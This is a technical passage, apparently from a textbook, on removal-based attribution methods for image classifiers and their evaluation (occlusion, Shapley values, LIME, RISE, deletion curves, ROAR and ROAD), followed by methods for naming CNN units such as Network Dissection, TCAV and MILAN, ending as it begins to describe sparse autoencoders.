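Poolpol and colleagues removed parts of an image to check heatmaps that other methods had produced. Removal can also produce a heatmap, by covering a region, running the network again, and crediting the region with the drop in the score. Most versions don't need access to the network's interior. The result is also close to what users want to know, such as whether the grebe's score would fall without the red eye. But something has to replace the eye, and choosing the replacement is much of the difficulty.

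### Covering one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) writes this method, occlusion, as

$$R_i = f(x) - f\big(x \odot (1 - m_i)\big)$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 inside patch $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the patch becomes zero. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In another, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded to lettering on a car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not show that the label depends on it.

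Occlusion runs the network once for each patch position. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-by-64 patch in steps of 8 pixels, which gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224-by-224 image. The patch size also affects the map, since a patch smaller than the evidence leaves some of it visible and a large one also covers neighbouring regions. In an appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and found 35 a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That choice rests on how the map looks, so it has more to do with plausibility than faithfulness.

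### When either of two features is enough

Occlusion also fails on the toy classifier that the gradient failed on. The classifier outputs 1 if a bird has a red eye, a white neck or both. If the bird has both, covering either one leaves the output at 1, so each feature gets zero credit, even though covering both lowers the output to 0. Such redundancy is common in photographs, because a bird's plumage repeats the same pattern over many patches.

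The Shapley value, with its average over every order of adding the features, handles this case. Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. For $d$ features, with $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

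The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$ sets, or about $10^{15}$ runs for 50 image regions. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in general. Programs can instead sample orders at random, and 200 orders of 50 regions take about 10,000 runs.

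The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey describe this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods. One option replaces an absent feature with values from other photographs, regardless of the rest of the picture. Another averages only over photographs that match the features still present. Suppose a network outputs 1 for a bird with a red eye and 0 otherwise, half of all birds have a red eye, and exactly those birds also have a white neck. For a bird with both, the first option gives the eye 0.5 and the neck 0, relative to the average output of 0.5. The second gives each 0.25, because a white neck is enough to predict a red eye. The second option avoids impossible combinations, such as a red eye without a white neck, but it credits a feature the network does not use.

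### Fitting a simple model to altered copies

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, estimates all the regions' effects together. A program first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies with random sets of superpixels greyed out and runs the classifier on each. Then it fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, where each entry of $z'$ is 1 if that superpixel is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises

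$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for copies closer to the original, as measured by the distance $D$. To keep the explanation readable, LIME limits how many superpixels can have a non-zero coefficient. Ribeiro and colleagues set this limit to ten for their photograph.

How LIME treats redundancy depends on the width $\sigma$. Suppose we fit a linear model with a constant term to the four versions of the toy bird, with and without each feature. If each removed feature multiplies a copy's weight by $a$, each coefficient is $a/(1+a)$. With equal weights, $a = 1$ and each feature gets 0.5. If each removal halves the weight, each feature gets 0.33, and if it cuts the weight to a tenth, each gets 0.09. A narrow neighbourhood therefore brings back occlusion's problem of giving redundant features little credit,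 because the copy with both features missing has little weight in the fit.

Lundberg and Lee removed this arbitrary choice in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) by deriving the weights that make the fitted coefficients equal to Shapley values. Their method, Kernel SHAP, reaches similar accuracy with fewer runs of the model than sampling the Shapley formula directly.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took about 10 minutes per photograph to explain predictions by Inception, a large CNN. They also noted that superpixels cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. A linear model may also fit badly even for images similar to the photograph, though the error of the fit gives some warning of this. LIME did expose a flaw in a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup posts about Christianity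 from those about atheism. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

### Random masks and optimised masks

Superpixels commit LIME to boundaries that may not match what the network uses. RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), from Petsiuk and colleagues, uses random masks instead. It draws a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones with equal probability, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph, and shifts it by a random amount. It then multiplies the photograph by the mask and records the class's probability. After $N$ masks $M_n$, the importance of pixel $\lambda$ is

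$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_n)\, M_n(\lambda)$$

This is approximately the average probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard CNNs. The coarse grid reduces the number of masks needed and avoids speckled images, which can make a network's output erratic.

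In the toy case, the eye and the neck each score 1, because the output is always 1 when either is visible. But a lake that the classifier ignores scores 0.75, because three of the four combinations of eye and neck give an output of 1. RISE's values are therefore useful for ranking pixels, but they do not divide the classifier's score among them. For example, when ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

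RISE needs only inputs and outputs, so it also works when a recurrent network produces the output. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to an image-captioning system, using the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far. This gave separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the same sentence.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for one mask instead of averaging over many. A mask $m$ has a value for each pixel, from 1 (keep) to 0 (delete), and $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the photograph with the deleted parts blurred. The search looks for a small deletion that destroys the score:

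$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\big(\Phi(x_0; m)\big)$$

The first term is the penalty for deleting, and the second is the remaining score for class $c$. The program runs 300 steps of gradient descent, each with a forward and a backward pass. For the toy bird, the best mask deletes both features when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. Gradient descent cannot reach this mask from the untouched photograph, because the score's gradient is zero there. Fong and Vedaldi start from a circular mask that already removes 99% of the score.

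Such a search can also exploit the network's weaknesses. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, it produced a mask with swirls along the rim of a cup, which lowered the score without hiding the cup. To prevent this, they optimised a coarse 28-by-28 mask, penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted the image slightly at random so that the mask couldn't depend on exact pixel positions. One mask for "chocolate sauce" then covered a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Editing the photograph by hand confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar did, and the training photographs they looked at seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

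| Method | Runs of the network per photograph | Toy bird with a red eye and a white neck |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 441 (64-pixel patch, steps of 8) | 0 for each |
| Shapley value, exact | $2^d$ for $d$ regions | 0.5 for each |
| LIME | 1,000 in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison | Up to 0.5 for each, depending on the weights |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 1 for each, but 0.75 for an irrelevant lake |
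| Optimised mask | 300, each with a backward pass | Deletes both |

### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal can also test a map from any method, including those based on gradients. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and plots the class's probability against the fraction removed. A good map should make the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred photograph and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better. Neither measure uses human-drawn boxes, so a map can score well by highlighting the road if the classifier recognises cars by the road.

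The same map can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If the toy bird's image has a lake in the background as a third, irrelevant region, a map that ranks the eye first, then the neck, then the lake has a deletion area of 0.5 and an insertion area of 0.83. Swapping the neck and the lake leaves the insertion area at 0.83, because the eye alone restores the full score, but raises the deletion area to 0.83, the worst possible for this bird. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to produce the output, while deletion tests whether the output persists without them.

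On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, RISE had the best deletion area (where lower is better) at 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for the sliding patch. It also led on insertion, with 0.727 compared with 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE builds its maps by masking pixels and recording the probability, which is nearly what these tests measure, so its lead is less impressive than the scores suggest.

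Petsiuk and colleagues also saw that removing pixels can add evidence. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon. They chose a blurred background for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred area from its surroundings.

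### Retraining on the damaged images

When greying out part of a photograph lowers the network's score, the network may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to an image unlike any in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect of unfamiliar images can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, while one trained on damaged photographs from the start classified 63.53% correctly, compared with 76.68% for intact photographs. Most of the information needed was therefore still there, and the first network failed largely because the images were unfamiliar.

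Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks on damaged images. It computes a map for every training and test photograph, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and trains five networks from scratch at each level. If the removed pixels were informative, the new networks' accuracy should fall steeply. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 versions of attribution methods with a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which uses the network. They used ImageNet and collections of bird and food photographs.

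The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the images, and a new network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored, so a poor result does not prove that the gradient is unfaithful. For example, the horse classifier relied on a tag in the corner of the photograph. A faithful map would highlight the tag, but with the tag removed, a new network could learn to recognise the horse. Accuracy might barely fall, and the faithful map would look like a failure. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different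 one, and that redundant evidence can hide a correct ranking until every copy is removed. They argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

They also showed the benefit of retraining in an experiment on generated data, where they knew that only four of the 16 features carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while they were removing useless features. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative ones.

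### The shape of the hole

Retraining creates a new problem, because the holes can reveal the label. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important leaves a hole where the object was, and the retrained network can predict the label from the hole's position. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

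They express this with mutual information $I$, which measures how much one variable tells about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the shape of the hole and $x'$ the image after removal:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the hole's shape is visible in the image, as it is with flat grey, and all the information in the shape is then added to the left side.

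Rong and colleagues proposed remove and debias (ROAD) as a replacement for ROAR. It fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the removed pixels are hard to detect. With this filling, they found that retraining changed the ranking of methods little, so ROAD skips it, which reduces computation by up to 99%. ROAD's rankings were also more consistent between removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first.

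ROAD still shares ROAR's bias towards blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data. This cannot add information about the network, yet it often improved the ROAR score. They traced the improvement to blur. On three image collections, including CUB, blurrier maps tended to score better, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had found the effect earlier on small images, where smoothing one method's maps made it score as well as Grad-CAM. One possible reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the missing content can be guessed when the holes are scattered, but not when a compact hole removes a whole part of the bird.

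### Choices that decide which method wins

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much depends on the replacement. They used 116 test cases and a classifier that sorted them into no lesion, benign and malignant with 57% accuracy. They removed patches in steps of 5%, replacing them with black, white or the darkest value in the image, or blocking them inside the network's attention. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

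| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocked in attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. Its results are too close to Grad-CAM's to tell which method is better, since their confidence intervals overlap in every row. HiResCAM clearly beats a random order in the last two rows, but not with black or white patches. A study that used only black patches might have concluded that none of these methods works.

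The choice of class mattered even more for Grad-CAM. Some attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three classes to make them comparable. With attention blocking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336, the joint best among class-specific maps, to 0.475, the worst of the eight class-independent maps. Part of a method's lead over plain attention may therefore come from using information about which class to explain.

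In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use the curves as a training target instead of a test. Their method, Ra-NEM, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to produce the maps. Each training round ranks the pixels, keeps a random number of the top ones, replaces the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjusts the second network to preserve the classifier's original output. Over many rounds, this optimises the area under the curve. Training for ResNet50 took 700 seconds on 10,000 photographs. Producing a map then takes about 0.003 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for RISE.

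Møller and colleagues scored each method on 1,000 other photographs by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area. Ra-NEM came first on three of four classifiers, with 0.607 on ResNet50 against 0.568 for RISE. On VGG16, RISE led with 0.532 and Ra-NEM came fifth with 0.395. Ra-NEM trains on essentially the same quantity used to score it, so its wins show that the optimisation works but are weaker evidence that its maps are more faithful in any other sense. A separate measure, also based on removal, was the share of the image one must remove to change the label. Ra-NEM needed 17% on ResNet50, against 24% for RISE.

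On ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN, Ra-NEM stays first when the replacement changes, but the methods behind it change order, although Møller and colleagues write that the ranking appears stable. In their main comparison, which deletes with zeros and inserts into a blurred image, Integrated Gradients scores 0.332 and RISE 0.253. When deletion and insertion both use zeros, RISE scores 0.267 and Integrated Gradients 0.191. RISE also scores higher when both use blur or both use noise.

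### A limit that better tests cannot remove

People may want an attribution to show whether raising a feature further would increase or decrease the output, but it can't always do so. Suppose a network has one input feature, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. If the output rises steadily from 0 to 1, a complete method, whose attributions add up to the change in output, must give the feature an attribution of 1. If the output instead rises to 1.5 when the feature is 0.75, then falls back to 1 when the feature reaches 1, the attribution is still 1. Yet raising the feature slightly above 1 would increase the output in the first case and decrease it in the second.

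Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves near an input, or for deciding whether it relies on a spurious feature. The result applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, where linear means roughly that adding two models' outputs also adds their attributions. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values meet both conditions. The result also requires that the possible models include sufficiently flexible functions, a condition neural networks easily meet.

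The theorem is about what a user can infer from an attribution, which differs from Sarpong and Commey's summary that disagreement between attribution methods is mathematically unavoidable. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show that attributions are useless for a typical bird classifier. It also does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete and does describe the response to a tiny change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a concrete question, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For the grebe, that could mean repainting the eye in several realistic colours and comparing the logits, without computing a heatmap.

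## Naming what the internal units of a convolutional network detect

Repainting the grebe's eye tests one guess about what a classifier uses, but someone has to make the guess first. A heatmap that highlights the bird's head doesn't show whether the network is responding to the red eye, the white throat or the shape of the bill. The network's feature maps are more informative, because each one belongs to a single filter. Researchers call a filter together with its feature map a unit, and several methods try to name what a unit detects, such as "red" or "dog's head". Zeiler and Fergus did this by looking at the image patches that activated each unit most. This is slow for a network with thousands of units, and two people may describe the same patches differently.

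### Comparing a unit with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the viewer with a measurement. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, a mask marks the pixels that show it. The procedure for a unit $k$ needs no training and no backward pass:

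1. Run every Broden image through the network and find the level $T_k$ that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image by interpolating between positions.
3. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. Call this region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
4. Compare the marked regions with the masks $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, using intersection over union (IoU):

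$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 80 pixels in total, the masks for "dog" cover 150, and 30 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 80 + 150 − 30 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 30/200 = 0.15, and the unit counts as a dog detector if no other concept scores higher.

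The cutoff of 0.04 is lax. If the marked regions and the masks are equally large, they need to share only about 8% of their pixels. But the procedure also keeps scores low, because every unit marks only about 0.5% of the pixels. If sky covers 10% of them, even a unit that marks only sky scores at most about 0.05. The example units on the project's web page for *Network Dissection* score between 0.058 and 0.293. A unit with a low score can still be a useful detector. A follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), examined a CNN trained to classify places, without "aeroplane" as a label. One of its units matched aeroplanes with an IoU of 0.09. A simple threshold on that unit's response separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

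Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, checked the automatic names against human judgement. They used AlexNet, an early CNN with five convolutional layers, trained to classify places. Some people wrote a phrase for each unit after seeing the image patches that activated it most strongly, and others judged whether the phrase fitted. Units whose phrases were judged to fit counted as interpretable. A third group then judged the human phrases and the automatic names for those units without knowing which was which.

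| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour units | Texture units | Object units | Automatic name accepted | Human phrase accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 22 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 109 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 127 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 114 | 71% | 91% |

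Units detect colours and textures in the earlier layers and objects in the deeper ones, as Zeiler and Fergus's pictures had suggested. In the last layer, the automatic name was acceptable for 71% of the interpretable units, or a little over half of all units in that layer. Some errors occur because Broden has no label for what a unit detects, so the unit scores badly or gets the nearest available name. For one unit, people wrote "windows" and the automatic name was "chequered".

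To compare networks, Zhou and colleagues counted how many different concepts the units of the last convolutional layer matched. ResNet's units matched the most, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG matched the most concepts per unit, so part of ResNet's lead comes from its wider layer. In Bau and colleagues' 2020 count for VGG-16, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, often with several units matching the same concept. A second network produced the masks for that count, and its average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some mismatches may come from that network's errors.

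The training task also affected what the units detected. Networks trained on images of places had more object detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's images of single objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no units that detected colour, presumably because its input contained none.

### Single units and mixtures of units

Naming units one by one makes sense only if individual units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. A layer's responses at one position form a list of numbers, and any weighted mixture of them defines a direction in the space of such lists. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures were as interpretable as the units themselves.

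Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 responses of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. If one unit responds to red ($r$) and another to white necks ($n$), rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new units, $(r+n)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(n-r)/\sqrt{2}$. The next layer can recover $r$ and $n$ exactly, so the classifier's outputs need not change, but neither new unit represents a single concept. After a random rotation of all 256 responses, the units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts.

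Units therefore match human concepts far more than they would by chance. The result also shows that a network can work equally well without nameable units. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, sharply reduced the number of matched concepts but left accuracy about the same, at 50.5% compared with 50.0%. Because the test compared units only with random mixtures, a carefully chosen mixture might still match a concept better than any single unit.

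### Switching units off

A unit can match "snow" perfectly without affecting the label the network predicts. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers set only that unit's output to zero and measure the accuracy again, which is called ablation. The first ablation results were discouraging for anyone naming units.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

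$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average response to the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on grebes and 2 on other birds has a selectivity of 0.5. Removing units tests whether the selective ones matter more to the network. In CNNs trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

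Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They took an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15% on bedrooms and 23% on youth hostels. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. Even a drop of 50 percentage points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by less than 0.14 points, so a unit can be vital to one class while barely affecting overall accuracy. In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the units caused a drop above 10% in some class. That proportion is probably a little inflated, because it uses each unit's largest drop across 365 classes, and some class will do badly by chance.

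The 2020 experiment by Bau and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing the important units on training photographs and measuring the effect on others. For "ski resort", the four most important units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The task was to tell ski resorts from all other places, with 50% as chance:

| Units removed from the layer of 512 | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
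|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern held for the other classes too. This is much stronger evidence than a matching name, although Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect and looked up the names afterwards. The experiment shows that the "snow" unit matters for recognizing ski resorts, but showing that it matters because of snow would also require changing the snow in the photographs.

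Ablation, like occlusion, can mislead when the evidence is redundant, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns of this for single units. The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average response did more damage than fixing it at zero.

Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks do not need selective units and sometimes do better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters early in training. These findings concern what networks need in general. Ablation is more relevant to explaining a particular trained classifier because it tests what that classifier uses, provided that one looks at individual classes.

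### A concept as a direction

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has already outlined in thousands of images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) lets users define a concept by example, with as few as 30 pictures in some tests. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", a program runs striped pictures and random pictures through the network and records the responses at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$. This vector can combine any number of units, so the concept does not need a unit of its own.

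The next step asks whether moving a photograph's responses a little way in that direction raises the class's logit. With $f(x)$ for the layer's responses to photograph $x$ and $h$ for the rest of the network up to the logit, the answer is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

In a layer with two units, the direction for "striped" might be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradient of the zebra logit for one zebra photograph might be $(2, -1)$. Their dot product is $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so a step of 0.1 towards "striped" raises the logit by about 0.04. For another photograph with gradient $(1, -2)$, $S$ is −1.0 and the same step lowers the logit. The score in testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) is the share of the class's photographs for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100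 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which "dotted" scored high for zebras.

The TCAV paper also reports a test with a known answer. The researchers printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on captions of varying reliability. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each relied on the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however reliable the captions were, and TCAV scored the picture higher than the caption. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's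 TCAV score. The test was small, but few methods that name concepts have passed one with a known answer.

The score counts only the sign of $S$, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photograph scores 1. It also has the gradient's problem with saturation, so neither concept gets a positive count for the toy bird with a red eye and a white neck. The result also depends on the example pictures used to define the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, apparently because the direction had picked up suits and ties.

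### Pictures made to activate a unit

Feature visualisation synthesises an image that activates a unit or a direction as strongly as possible, instead of searching existing photographs. A program starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes them along the gradient of the response. The gradient calculation is the same as for an attribution map, but it is repeated over many steps. Kim and colleagues used this method to check their concept directions and got recognisable patterns for knitted textures and corgis. They also cite an earlier image synthesised for "dumbbell", which included an arm holding the weight. TCAV also indicated that "arms" mattered to that class.

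Geirhos and colleagues objected in 2023 that such images can mislead. For example, a unit's response might be $r + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 5)$, where $r$ is the redness of a patch, between 0 and 1, and $s$ is the contrast of its stripes, which never exceeds 5 in real photographs. The second term is always zero on photographs, so the unit detects red. But the search can push $s$ far above 5 and produce an image covered in stripes. A viewer would then name the unit "striped", which is wrong for real photographs. Checking the name against them would reveal the mistake.

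### Names written by a model

A fixed list of concepts cannot describe a unit that responds to grass only when animals are nearby. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. People first described what the strongest responses of 20,000 units had in common, with three descriptions per unit. MILAN learned from these descriptions to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ for a set $E$ of 15 images with the active regions highlighted. An LSTM learned $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any unit at all. MILAN then picks the description with the highest value of

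$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term raises the scores of phrases that are rare in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 across all units, while "grass near animals" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the scores are −1.70 and −0.97, so the more specific phrase scores higher even though people would use it less often.

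*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) replaces the human descriptions with CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and a fitting text have a large inner product. The method calculates this product for every test image with every word, records the unit's average response to each image, and picks the word whose products follow the responses most closely. If a unit responds with 5, 4 and 0 to three photographs, "red" with products of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 fits better than "water" with 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Users can supply any list of words, whereas MILAN is limited by its collection of descriptions, as *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such names, points out. However, CLIP's mistakes carry over into the names.

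The usual test compares automatic names with human ones. On an AlexNet that MILAN had not trained on, MILAN's descriptions scored 0.38 for similarity in meaning to people's descriptions, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection's. *DeViL* (2023) later reported averages of 0.382 for its own method and 0.362 for MILAN. MILAN's mistakes include calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and a crowd "athletes".

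Agreement of this kind is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the people and the program both look at the same 15 images. A unit also responds more weakly to many other images, and the next layer uses those responses too. A name can therefore fit the top 15 images perfectly and be wrong for most of what the unit contributes. Network Dissection has the same weakness, since it ignores 99.5% of positions.

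A better test of a name is whether it predicts what happens when the unit is removed. The MILAN paper trained a network on ten classes of photograph, with the correct class name printed in the corner of half of them. On test photographs with random names in the corner, the network was 58.8% accurate, compared with 69.9% without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of 1,024 units. Removing just 13 of these, starting with those that mattered least on ordinary photographs, raised accuracy by 4.9 points. Choosing from all the units in the same order, without using the names, raised it by less than 1 point. The gain fell to 3.1 points when the number of units to remove was chosen without using the misleading photographs, but the names had still identified something the network used.

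### Units with several meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated patterns, so they have no single correct name. Bau and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both jets and white ellipsoids. People described a unit in another network as "dog faces and cupcakes", but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. In the MILAN paper, removing units whose descriptions combined very different words reduced accuracy less than removing units at random. This suggests that polysemantic units matter less, although a description that omits one of a unit's patterns would cause that unit to be wrongly counted as not polysemantic.

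One explanation is superposition. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) summarises this as the idea that a network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of unit responses instead of its own unit. Suppose two units respond with $(1, 0)$ to a dog's face, $(0, 1)$ to a car and $(0.7, 0.7)$ to a cupcake. The first unit responds to dogs and cupcakes, and the second to cars and cupcakes, but the two responses together usually distinguish all three.

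A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions without any labels. It is a small extra network that turns a layer's responses $x$ into a longer list $z$ and then rebuilds $x$ from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

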